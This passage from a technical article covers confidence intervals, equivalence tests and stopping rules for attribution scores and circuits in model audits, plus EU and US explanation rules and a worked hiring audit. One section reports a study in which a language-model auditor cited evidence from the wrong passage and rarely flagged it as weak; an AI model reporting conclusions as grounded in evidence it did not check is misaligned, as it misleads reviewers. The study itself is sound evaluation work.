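It also helps to report the smallest tolerance at which the test would pass, so that readers can apply their own. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of what language models can report about their own computation. For an attribution score, the smallest passing tolerance is the absolute estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, which in the example is 0.014 before the extra draws and 0.009 after them. That study had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for an interval to exclude chance even when an effect is far too small to matter. Similarly, a score of 0.002 with a standard error of 0.0005 is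 clearly different from zero but well within a tolerance of 0.01.

Passing the test shows that a feature's score is small, but the feature may still be important. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) note in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* that a Shapley value is close to zero when a variable is highly correlated with many others, or when it is predictive only in combination with all the others. For example, if a model's output rises by 0.15 only when all of its 20 features are present, each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.0075, which is within the tolerance.

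### Stopping when the result looks right

Ordinary intervals and tests assume that the auditor did not use the results to decide when to stop sampling. Suppose two features are tied, and the auditor tests their difference at the 5% level after each batch of draws, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false finding is about 14% with five checks and 25% with twenty. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a false finding is certain with unlimited checks. An auditor who adds draws until the interval for sex falls within the tolerance has the same problem.

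Stopping once the standard error is small enough does much less harm, because the decision does not depend on which result the scores favour. Covert and Lee's stopping rule works this way, and so does the one in *SIM-Shapley* (2025), a variant of KernelSHAP. The sampling may still stop before a rare, large contribution turns up.

Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that keep sampling until they can confirm the top K features. StableSHAP begins with 100 draws per feature. If it cannot separate features i and j, it discards their draws, calculates how many it would need, and draws that many afresh:

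$$n'=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2\bigl(\tilde\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_j^2\bigr)$$

Here σ̃ is the standard deviation of a single contribution, and z is 1.96 for an error rate α of 5%. If the gap is 0.02 and both standard deviations are 0.2, each feature needs 768 draws. If the true gap is exactly 0.02, 768 draws per feature give only about a 50% chance of confirming the order, and twice as many give about an 80% chance.

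Discarding the old draws makes each test valid on its own, but every round adds another chance of error. For two tied features, three rounds at the 10% level could produce a false result 27% of the time. To prevent this, an auditor can fix the maximum number of rounds in advance and divide the permitted error rate among them.

SPRT-SHAP keeps all its draws and, after every 1,000 coalitions, calculates how much more likely the scores are if the gap is as large as it appears than if there is no gap. In the experiments, it stopped when this ratio reached 8, a threshold meant to limit the error rate to 10%. The rule comes from Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test, which guarantees its error rate only if the user fixes the alternative hypothesis in advance. SPRT-SHAP takes the alternative from the data it is testing, so the guarantee does not carry over. With one close rival, a ratio of 8 corresponds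 to a lead of 2.35 standard errors. If two features are tied, there is more than a 10% chance that one will lead the other by this much at some point during the 50 checks the experiments allowed.

Both algorithms nevertheless stayed within the permitted error rates in those experiments. At the 10% level, the highest error rate for any input was 10% for StableSHAP and 0% for SPRT-SHAP. But the comparison included only inputs for which the algorithm reached a verdict in at least 90% of runs, which leaves out most near-ties, where errors are most likely. SPRT-SHAP also reached a verdict much less often than StableSHAP. At the 10% level, it could not reliably confirm the order of the top five features on any of the five datasets.

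### Tests that allow constant checking

Anytime-valid methods let the auditor check after every draw. Zhou and colleagues use them to look for groups of inputs on which an AI system performs badly, and describe them as betting. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, fixing each bet before seeing the next result. If the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, whatever the betting strategy. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis as soon as the stake reaches 20.

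An auditor can use the same idea to show that an effect is negligible. Suppose contributions lie between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.01. The auditor bets against the hypothesis that the score is 0.01 or more by multiplying a stake by 1.01 − c after each draw, where c is the recorded contribution. If the hypothesis is true, this factor averages at most 1. The auditor also multiplies a second stake by 1.01 + c after each draw, to bet against the hypothesis that the score is −0.01 or less. Once both stakes have reached 20, the auditor can conclude that the score is within the tolerance.

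This also protects against rare, large contributions. In the earlier example, a sample of 96 zeros gave an ordinary interval of zero width. In the betting test, the same sample raises each stake only to 2.6, and reaching 20 would take 302 zeros in a row.

The betting test needs a larger sample than an ordinary equivalence test with a fixed sample size. If the true score is zero and contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the betting test typically needs roughly 400 draws, while the ordinary test has an 80% chance of passing with 214.

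For rankings, an auditor can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one contains the target. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) constructs such intervals for bounded observations and stops when the best option's interval no longer overlaps the others. An explainer could use the same stopping rule to identify the leading feature.

### Averages of absolute scores

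Noise inflates the average of a feature's absolute scores. If every true score is zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.063, the expected average is 0.063 × √(2/π), or 0.050. With 1,000 applicants and independent errors, the 95% confidence interval for this average runs from 0.048 to 0.053, which excludes the true value of zero. The same noise would raise the average of a feature with a true score of 0.10 for everyone only to 0.103, so noise makes weak features look stronger relative to important ones.

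Using four times as many draws per applicant halves the inflation in absolute scores for a feature whose true scores are zero. For squared scores, the auditor can subtract the squared standard error, which is the amount by which the square of an estimate exceeds the square of the true score on average. Absolute scores have no such simple correction because the absolute value function has a kink at zero.

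### Inference for population SHAP

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, show how to build valid confidence intervals for the average absolute or squared SHAP value in a population. These SHAP values explain the true average outcome for people with given features, such as the actual default rate of borrowers with a certain income and savings, rather than the output of a trained model. The researcher has to estimate both this outcome function and its SHAP values, so a plain average of the estimated values contains errors from both estimates.

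Their method adds two corrections. It takes two independent people, one with features X and the other with features X′ and outcome Y′, and calculates

$$|\phi(X)|^p+\gamma(X)\bigl[\psi(X,X';\mu)-\phi(X)\bigr]+\alpha(X')\bigl[Y'-\mu(X')\bigr]$$

In this formula, μ is the estimated outcome function, φ the estimated SHAP value, and ψ the Shapley value with the second person as the only baseline. The power p is 1 for absolute values and 2 for squares. The γ term corrects errors in φ by comparing it with Shapley values computed from μ. The α term corrects errors in μ by comparing its predictions with real outcomes.

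The program estimates μ, φ and the weights γ and α on separate data, then averages the expression over all pairs of people. The weights cancel the direct effect of small estimation errors, so only their squares and products remain. If these shrink fast enough as the sample grows, the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors is valid in large samples.

Whitehouse and colleagues also smooth out the kink in the absolute value by replacing |u| with |u| tanh(β|u|). With β = 100, a score of 0.05 barely changes, while a score of 0.005 becomes 0.0023. As the sample grows, β has to rise fast enough for the smoothing error to disappear, but more slowly than the square root of the sample size.

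If a feature has no importance for anyone, the variance in the formula is zero and the normal approximation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it too wide. Morzywołek and colleagues instead smooth the feature's importance across people with similar characteristics, then test whether it is zero for everyone.

The interval from Whitehouse and colleagues describes the population that supplied the data, not the lender's model. If sex helps predict default in that population, the interval can lie well above zero even though the model never uses sex. To study the model, an auditor could in principle replace the real outcomes with the model's outputs. The outcome function is then the model, which the auditor can evaluate exactly, so the correction with α disappears.

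### Intervals that include uncertainty about the model

For a claim about the world, an interval also has to cover uncertainty about the model. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) shows that refitting the model many times does not always capture this uncertainty. In the paper's simulation, two features are highly correlated but only one affects the outcome. Linear models fitted to 100 subsamples consistently underestimated that feature's importance, so the spread of their estimates did not include the true value.

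One of their alternatives takes every model whose training loss is close to the lowest achievable and reports the range of their explanations. The cutoff depends on how far training loss can differ from expected loss on new data. With high probability, the range includes the explanation of the best possible model. But the intervals tend to be wide, and the guarantee holds only for fairly simple classes of models. Finding the ends of the range is also a hard optimization problem, which the researchers solve approximately. Their two Bayesian methods give narrower intervals but require a prior distribution over models.

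*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) keeps the structure of a decision tree fixed and varies only the probabilities in its leaves, as if a few extra observations of unknown class had arrived. Suppose a leaf contains 20 borrowers, 8 of whom defaulted. With two extra borrowers, its default rate could range from 8/22 to 10/22, or 36% to 45%, and the SHAP values vary accordingly. The resulting intervals do not account for the possibility that a retrained tree would split on different features.

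### When bias ruins the interval

All these intervals can fail if the estimate is biased, for example because the explainer used too few path points or a poorly fitting surrogate. Suppose the bias is 0.006 and a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.12. The last column gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contain the target:

| Draws | Standard error | Bias in standard errors | Actual coverage |
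|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 400 | 0.006 | 1 | 83% |
| 3,600 | 0.002 | 3 | 15% |
| 14,400 | 0.001 | 6 | less than 0.01% |

When an estimator is biased, more draws make the coverage worse because they narrow the interval around the wrong value. If the auditor knows an upper limit on the bias, extending the interval by that limit at both ends restores the coverage. An equivalence test then passes only if the widened interval lies within the tolerance.

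Rounded outputs can make this impossible. One of the decision models that Brom and Weigang (2026) audited in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* was available only through an online service that rounds probabilities to two decimals. With that rounding, none of the methods they tested gave intervals with the stated coverage for the effect of a word. Each output can be off by up to 0.005, so the difference between two outputs can be off by up to 0.01. These errors may partly cancel in an average over coalitions, but an auditor who cannot show that they do has to allow for a bias of up to 0.01. No number of draws would then be enough to pass the test with a tolerance of 0.01.

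## What current proposals and audit rules ask for

Auditors can put intervals around attribution scores, but they also need to agree on what to report. The most detailed proposal is a ten-item checklist from Sarpong and Commey, who illustrate it with a short report on a credit-risk model:

| Item | What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and output | Boosted trees; one person's probability of default |
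| 2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | 14 columns of credit data |
| 3 | Baseline or reference data | Training distribution, 1,000 reference samples |
| 4 | How absent features get their values | From the reference data, without regard to the present features |
| 5 | Path or coalition sampling | Exact tree algorithm |
| 6 | Mathematical properties the method satisfies | Seven, including that the scores add up correctly |
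| 7 | Approximation and randomness | "Exact computation; no sampling error" |
| 8 | A check that scores change if the model or its training labels are randomized | Passed for a randomized model |
| 9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Item 7 of Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the reporting of noise. It includes the permitted approximation error and the number of samples or steps. For methods that sample, it also includes random seeds, variance estimates and convergence diagnostics "where feasible". It does not specify how many reruns are enough or which sources of chance the variance should include. The checklist is a proposal to authors and reviewers, not an agreed standard.

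### "No sampling error"

In the credit example, the answer to item 7 is probably wrong. Tree SHAP computes exact scores for a given set of reference rows, but here those rows are 1,000 samples from the training distribution. If the training set is larger than that, a different 1,000 rows would give different scores. The checklist puts the number of reference samples under item 3 and sampling error under item 7, which makes it easy to overlook the error from sampling the reference data.

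Suppose the score for sex varies from row to row with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is 0.0032. If the score is 0.005 and the tolerance is 0.01, a reader who trusts "no sampling error" will conclude that the effect is negligible. But the 90% interval runs from −0.0002 to 0.0102, so the equivalence test narrowly fails.

The phrase would be correct if the 1,000 rows were the whole training set, or if the auditor defined the target as the score relative to exactly those rows. Otherwise, the auditor can get the standard error with little extra computation. The reported score is the average of the scores against each row, so the auditor can record those 1,000 scores and divide their standard deviation by √1,000.

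Sarpong and Commey's other example, an image classifier explained with integrated gradients, does better on item 7. They use 200 path points and report an integration error below 1% compared with a run of 2,000 points.

The credit example also does not meet item 9, because it includes no measure of stability. It reports infidelity, which measures how poorly the scores predict the effect of small random changes to the input. The auditor multiplies each feature's change by its score, adds up the results, and compares the total with the actual change in the output. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two. A value of 0.012 means a typical gap of about 0.11, which is large for a probability of default.

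Infidelity cannot replace a standard error, because even an exact Shapley value can have high infidelity. Suppose a model has one feature and outputs its value, and the applicant's value is 2 above the average. The Shapley value is exactly 2. Changing the feature by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1, but the infidelity formula predicts a change of 0.2.

No item on the checklist covers how the scores change when the developer retrains the model. Sarpong and Commey treat a score as a deterministic function of the model and the input, and list uncertainty from training as an open problem. An auditor whose claim covers future versions of a model would have to add an item on retraining.

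Current proposals are stricter about comparisons between attribution methods. Before reporting that two methods disagree, researchers should check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features. They should then compare the methods' baselines and ways of filling in absent features, and measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger compute budget. The disagreement counts as real only if it remains after these checks.

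### Distributions instead of single runs

Hwang and colleagues argue that nobody should present a single SHAP run as the explanation. They propose running the explainer several times, summarizing the results with measures sensitive to changes in rank, and comparing the disagreement with random reference models. Their five-run report on the refused German applicant illustrates this approach.

They also define when a case has multiple explanations. Let φ and φ′ be the scores from two independent runs, δ a measure of the distance between them, and τ a threshold. The case has multiple explanations if

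$$\Pr\bigl[\delta(\phi,\phi')>\tau\bigr]\ge\alpha$$

The user has to choose α, and Hwang and colleagues never set it in their experiments. Five runs give only a crude estimate of the probability that two runs disagree. If one run has a different top three from the other four, then four of the ten run pairs disagree. The smallest estimate above 0 is therefore 40%, so an auditor who sets α at 5% reaches the same verdict as one who sets it at 40%.

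This definition includes model training in a run. That suits a study of a whole modelling process, but an auditor explaining one refusal should keep the model fixed.

A lender could rerun the explainer for individual refusals even if doing so for a full audit would take too long. In Hwang and colleagues' credit experiment, one explanation took roughly 10 seconds. At that speed, five runs for one refused borrower would take less than a minute, while five runs for all 9,000 borrowers in the test set would take about five days.

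It is less clear what the lender should then tell an applicant whose main reasons keep changing, as they did in the German example. Hwang and colleagues leave for future work how to explain such variation to non-experts.

### A threshold of 0.8 for circuits

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much the result changes when researchers resample the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the circuits found on at least 100 bootstrap datasets have a mean pairwise Jaccard index above 0.8. Researchers could still publish a circuit that misses the threshold, but with a warning about its reliability.

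Few of their own circuits would pass the 0.8 threshold. The average index in their bootstrap experiments was 0.56. The GPT-2 circuit for subject-verb agreement did exceed 0.8, but it has only one connection.

Méloux and colleagues do not derive the 0.8 threshold, and they say that principled thresholds need wider discussion. A lower threshold would be enough to rule out chance, because small random circuits barely overlap.

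The threshold also doesn't correspond to a fixed strength of evidence. With more prompts, the average scores become more precise and fewer borderline connections move in or out of the circuit, so the same model can fail with 100 prompts and pass with 10,000. The index also depends on circuit size. If two circuits differ in one connection, their index is 8/10, or 0.8, when each has nine connections, but 3/5, or 0.6, when each has four.

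A bigger problem for safety audits is that the index describes the whole circuit, while the claim may concern one component. Suppose each bootstrap dataset gives a circuit with nine connections. Eight are always the same, and the ninth is one of two others, each appearing half the time. Half of all pairs of circuits are then identical and the other half have an index of 0.8, so the mean is 0.9. The circuit passes comfortably, even if the auditor's claim is about one of the two varying connections, each of which is missing from half the circuits.

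The opposite can happen in a larger circuit. The earlier example with 30 connections had an index of 0.71 and would fail, although a claim about one of its 20 permanent connections may be well supported. An auditor should therefore report both the index and how often the component in question appears.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest reporting the coefficient of variation of the circuit's error, which is the standard deviation of the error rate divided by its mean. This number can mislead readers if it is reported without the error rate. A circuit that disagrees with the full model on 69% of prompts in every bootstrap dataset has a coefficient of 0, which looks perfect. A far more accurate circuit, with a mean error rate of 1% and a standard deviation of 1%, has a coefficient of 1.

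Méloux and colleagues' remaining recommendations concern choices that resampling cannot test. They ask researchers to justify their method's settings, check how the circuit changes under other settings, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, they added noise at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. A study that used only that strength could give a poor picture of the circuit's stability.

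### Evidence from the wrong case

These proposals would give an audit's readers more information, but they work only if the audit's conclusions depend on the evidence it cites. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested for this dependence with a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the auditor. The model had to write a report on each of 60 passages from 11 legal and policy documents on AI governance, identifying the main issues and citing evidence for each finding.

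The auditor always had the passage and the same instructions, but the evidence varied. Surface evidence consisted of key sentences and notes drawn from the passage. Internal evidence described how another model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage, including labels for patterns of activity and lists of words that its middle layers favored. In a control condition, the auditor received internal evidence from a different passage in the same format, but was not told that it came from a different passage.

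Across ten conditions, the auditor wrote 600 reports. Human reviewers scored the 240 reports from the four main conditions on scales from 1 to 5, using reference answers written without sight of the reports. A high score is good except in the last column:

| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
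| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Shuffling the evidence made the reports worse. Correctness was lower than with surface evidence in 54 of the 60 cases. But the auditor hardly became more cautious about citing evidence. It cited an average of 9.65 pieces per report when the internal evidence came from the wrong passage, compared with 10.13 when it came from the right one. It used 96% of the available activity labels when the evidence was shuffled and 93% when it was genuine.

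The misuse scores partly follow from the design, because the auditor had no internal evidence to misuse when given surface evidence, and only irrelevant internal evidence in the shuffled condition. The correctness scores are more informative. Of the 60 shuffled reports, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness while relying on evidence from the wrong passage, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions were right would have accepted most of these reports.

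If the 60 cases were independent, the 95% interval for 39 out of 60 would be 52% to 76%. The passages come from only 11 documents, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The auditor could reach correct conclusions without the internal evidence because it could read the passage. Similarly, an auditor of a credit model may find plausible reasons for a refusal using common sense and the applicant's file, whatever the attribution scores are. Swapping in another applicant's scores would show whether the auditor's conclusions depend on the scores.

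Combining surface and internal evidence produced the most useful reports, but this doesn't show that internal evidence helps. The combined package averaged about 23 pieces of evidence, compared with about three in the surface package, so the improvement may come from the amount or variety of the material. The auditor was also a small model, far weaker than the best current ones, and Yoo did not test human auditors.

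Another experiment in the study shows why the interval matters as well as the estimate. Yoo looked for layers in Gemma that affect its answers about whether a provision requires or permits something. Yoo copied activity from an intact prompt into a corrupted one and measured how much of the correct answer's lead returned. Layer 7 passed, with an average recovery of 0.197 against a threshold of 0.094. But the 95% interval ran from 0.030 to 0.397, so the true recovery could well be below the threshold. With a differently worded prompt, no layer passed. Yoo therefore treats the result as a narrow finding that depends on the prompt.

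### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organization bases on the output of a high-risk AI system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, text as of 27 July 2026). The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right has exceptions, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

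Article 86 requires explanations but does not mention their uncertainty. It does not mention attribution scores either, so an organization may be able to comply without them. If an organization does use them to identify the main elements of a decision, the article does not specify how precise they must be.

The word "meaningful" arguably already implies some precision. The European consumer organization BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If an explainer names savings as the main reason in one run and credit history in the next, an applicant who receives only the first answer may dispute the wrong reason. On this reading, an organization would have to make sure that its main reasons stay the same when the explainer is rerun, but Article 86 does not explicitly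 require this.

### US rules for lenders and banks

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on credit notices also calls for creditors to explain a refusal by giving the principal reasons, but not to report how uncertain those reasons are.

There is still a good argument that sampling noise matters under this rule. Lenders may choose how to select reasons, but once a lender has chosen a method, the model and the application determine which reasons come first. A noisy explainer may rank other reasons first, and the notice would then misstate the result of the lender's own method. A lender that wants to defend its notices would benefit from knowing how often this happens, though the commentary does not require it to find out.

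Guidance for banks on managing the risks of their models is less specific. In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The announcement lists the new guidance's topics, such as testing, validation and monitoring, but mentions neither explanations of individual decisions nor sampling error. It also withdraws a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should assess credit-scoring models.

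The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a bank's use of a language model.

Still, a bank could reasonably apply the guidance to the explainer as well as to the credit model. The OCC defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. KernelSHAP arguably fits this definition, since it estimates scores by running a regression on sampled coalitions. If the bank treats KernelSHAP as a model, testing and validating it would naturally include measuring how much its scores change between runs.

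Neither Article 86, nor the credit commentary, nor the OCC's announcement explicitly requires reporting the sampling error of an explanation. US bank regulators may return to the subject, because they plan to ask for public comments on model risk and banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the current guidance leaves out.

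## Matching the evidence to the audit's claim

The precision an audit needs depends on its claim. An interval of ±0.02 is narrow enough to show that low income cut an applicant's score by 0.15, but too wide to show that sex changed it by less than 0.01. Checklists such as Sarpong and Commey's don't specify how precise an audit must be for a given claim. The rules that follow are recommendations based on the evidence on how much attribution scores vary and why, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them.

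| Claim | Target quantity | What to resample | Interval or test | Undetermined if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score has a certain size | Exact score for one input, or its average over a population | Explainer draws for one input; whole inputs for an average | 95% interval | The interval contains values that would lead to different decisions |
| Some features rank highest | Order of the exact scores | Draws that score all features together | Paired test of the order | The test cannot separate a reported feature from the next one |
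| A feature has no real effect | Average score, and the spread of scores between inputs | Whole inputs, with their draws | Equivalence test with a preset tolerance | The 90% interval crosses the tolerance |
| Two models or groups differ | Difference between their scores | Inputs that both models score; people within each group | Interval or equivalence test for the difference | The interval contains both negligible and important differences |

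### Size and ranking

For a claim about one person, each draw should use a fresh background row so that the interval covers the choice of background data. For a claim about a population, the auditor has to resample people, or prompts and their templates, not just rerun the explainer on the same inputs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes the same mistake in tests of language models. Repeating a test on the same questions measures the noise in the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions.

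If the interval for income runs from 0.01 to 0.09, the auditor can report the direction of the effect but not whether the effect is large. The report should then give the range and leave out words such as "major" or "minor".

To test a ranking, the auditor can use Goldwasser and Hooker's rank check if the scores have independent errors, and a paired test of the differences otherwise. If two features' contributions are independent and each have a standard deviation of 0.20, the auditor needs about 6,300 draws for an 80% chance of confirming a gap of 0.01, and about 25,000 for a gap of 0.005. It therefore makes sense to decide beforehand which gaps are too small to matter, and to report features separated by such gaps as tied.

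For a circuit, the auditor should resample the prompts and find the circuit again each time, as Méloux and colleagues do, then report how often the component in question appears.

### No effect

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of language models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), shows how to claim "no effect" carefully. They gave five models job and loan applications, and descriptions of emergency patients, under names that signal race and gender. An earlier study had found that models ranked some minority applicants lower, by up to 0.067 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to know whether they could exclude an effect of that size.

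Vohra and Ravikiran's first estimate for hiring had an interval from −0.15 to 0.20 positions, which was too wide. After they added 12,000 candidate slots, the interval ran from −0.044 to 0.060, and an equivalence test excluded a penalty larger than 0.052. The data could exclude only penalties above 0.132 positions for loans and 0.232 for emergency patients. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore describe a penalty of 0.067 in those two areas as "neither detected nor excluded". An attribution audit should use the same wording when its interval crosses the tolerance.

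They also planted effects of known size to check that their method could find them. It recovered a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the interval for the smaller one included zero. An auditor of a credit or hiring model can run the same kind of check by adding 0.02 to the model's output for every woman and rerunning the explainer with the same draws. With men as the background data, the score for sex should rise by exactly 0.02. If it stays at zero, the software may have dropped the feature, which can happen under KernelSHAP's default limit of ten features.

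An auditor can claim that an effect exceeds the tolerance only if the whole interval lies beyond it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) applies this rule to AI research agents. An agent's result counts as an improvement only if the lower confidence bound reaches the smallest useful gain, which the evaluator sets in advance.

### Differences between models or groups

When comparing two models, the auditor should use the same people, background rows and feature orders for both, then analyse the difference for each person. Suppose each person's estimated score has a standard deviation of 0.08 in both models, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. With 1,000 people, the average difference has a standard error of 0.0011. Using separate samples for the two models would raise it to 0.0036. In Wang's example with 164 programming problems, two language models had to differ by about 11 percentage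 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing the answers reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4.

A small average difference can hide many individual changes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of a language model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but on 17.66% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong (9.12% in one direction and 8.54% in the other). With that much disagreement, showing that the accuracies differ by less than 2 points would take 2,730 problems. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found none with a numerical margin set in advance. A lender that replaces its model should likewise report how many applicants' main reasons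 changed, as well as the average change in each score.

Groups consist of different people, so the auditor has to resample within each group. A difference between groups can also come from their other characteristics. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's comparisons, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to White applicants. But the applications differed between the two groups. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

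### A worked audit

A hypothetical company uses a model that scores job applications between 0 and 1. The auditor has to determine whether the model relies on applicants' sex by more than 0.01.

The inputs are women's applications from the past year, and the background data are men's from the same year. For each draw, the explainer picks a random man and a random feature order. It builds an application with the woman's values for the features that come before sex in the order and the man's values for those that come after. It then runs the model twice, with sex set first to "man" and then to "woman", and records the change in the output. A woman's Shapley value for sex is the average of this change over all men and orders.

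In a pilot, the auditor scores 100 women with 10 draws each. The variance across one woman's draws is 0.04 on average, so the explainer's standard deviation is 0.20. The 100 women's average scores have a variance of 0.0065. Explainer noise accounts for 0.04/10 = 0.004 of this. The remaining 0.0025 is real variation between women, a standard deviation of 0.05.

With n women and m draws each, the standard error of the overall average is

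$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{n}+\frac{0.20^2}{nm}}$$

The auditor can afford 10,000 draws in the main run. The last column shows how often an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass if the true average were zero:

| Women | Draws each | Standard error | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0021 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00255 | 98% |
| 400 | 25 | 0.0032 | 86% |
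| 100 | 100 | 0.0054 | 17% |

As with baselines and path points, a fixed number of draws gives the most precise estimate when it covers as many women as possible. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the general rule for tests of coding agents, that a fixed number of runs gives the smallest variance when each run uses a different variant of a task. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) plans its tests of AI search systems similarly, using the variances from an earlier audit of 96 questions to forecast the precision of designs with more questions or more repeats.

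There are still two good reasons to use more than one draw per woman. First, repeated draws let the auditor separate real variation between women from explainer noise, which is essential here. Second, preparing an application may take time or money. If preparing one takes as much time or money as c draws, the best number of draws per woman is (0.20/0.05)√c, or 4√c. When c is six, that is about ten.

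The auditor chooses 1,000 women with 10 draws each. The pilot of 100 women gives only a rough estimate of the spread between women, which could be anywhere from about 0.026 to 0.066. Over that range, the standard error of the main run would be between 0.0022 and 0.0029, so the plan is safe.

This design can't support a claim about any individual woman, because with ten draws her score has a standard error of 0.063. To estimate her score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the auditor needs (1.96 × 0.20/0.01)², or about 1,537 draws for her alone.

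### When the average hides the effect

The main run gives an average score for sex of −0.002, with a 90% interval from −0.006 to 0.002. The equivalence test passes easily, but it would be wrong to report that the model hardly uses sex.

The reason is the spread between women, which is again about 0.05 in the main run (interval roughly 0.044 to 0.056). If every woman's true score were within 0.01 of zero, the spread could not exceed 0.01. Many women must therefore have scores further from zero, and the positive and negative ones cancel in the average.

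The auditor's plan named two kinds of job to examine separately, and 500 of the women had applied for each. The average score for sex is −0.052 in applications for warehouse jobs and +0.048 in those for office jobs, each with a standard error of about 0.003, so both effects are far outside the tolerance. If the plan had not named these groups, the auditor could have found the pattern by searching the results, but would have needed a fresh sample to test it.

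The spread of the scores after subtracting explainer noise is a better measure than the average absolute score. Averaging absolute scores would not have solved the problem, because the noise inflates the average.

Signed averages fail even more completely when the auditor draws the inputs and the background data from the same pool of applicants, because the expected average is then zero for every feature of every model. Swapping the applicant and the background row reverses the sign of the Shapley value, so the two comparisons cancel. The same is true of integrated gradients along a straight line. The auditor would learn nothing about the model from an average of zero, which is why this audit compares women with men.

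### The finding as it should appear

The audit report could put the result like this:

> The model relies on applicants' sex by more than the tolerance of 0.01. Being a woman lowered scores for warehouse jobs by an average of 0.052 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.058) and raised scores for office jobs by an average of 0.048 (0.042 to 0.054). Both intervals allow for testing two groups. The average over all women was −0.002 (90% interval −0.006 to 0.002), which is within the tolerance only because the two effects cancel. These figures are Shapley values for version 3 of the model, with background data from men who applied in the same year. The auditor scored 1,000 randomly chosen women with 10 draws each, using a new background row and feature order for every draw. The intervals account for the random choice of women, background rows and feature orders. The auditor set the tolerance, the two job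 types, the sample size and the stopping rule before scoring anyone. The findings do not give reliable Shapley values for individual women, cover retrained versions of the model, or measure discrimination through other features, such as career breaks.

Suppose instead that the auditor had planned to test only the average, with 400 women and 25 draws each, and had got an estimate of 0.006 with a 90% interval from 0.001 to 0.011. Because the interval includes the tolerance of 0.01, the result would be inconclusive. The report should then state: "The audit did not determine whether the average effect is below 0.01. It could be as high as 0.011." It would be wrong to call this result a pass or evidence of discrimination above the tolerance.

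### Who fixes the choices, and when

The auditor, not the company that owns the model, should set the seeds, background data and stopping rule. The company should hand over the complete pool of applications and a frozen copy of the model. The auditor should then file a dated plan with someone who has no stake in the result, such as a regulator, before the main run. The plan can include pilot results, but the pilot's draws should stay out of the final estimate.

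Suppose the true average effect is exactly 0.01. A single equivalence test wrongly passes the model 5% of the time. A company that tried 20 seeds, each with a new sample, would get at least one pass 64% of the time and could submit that run. To prevent this, the auditor can take the seed from a public source that nobody controls, such as a lottery draw held after the plan is filed. The auditor should also save the sampled rows and orders, because fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable.

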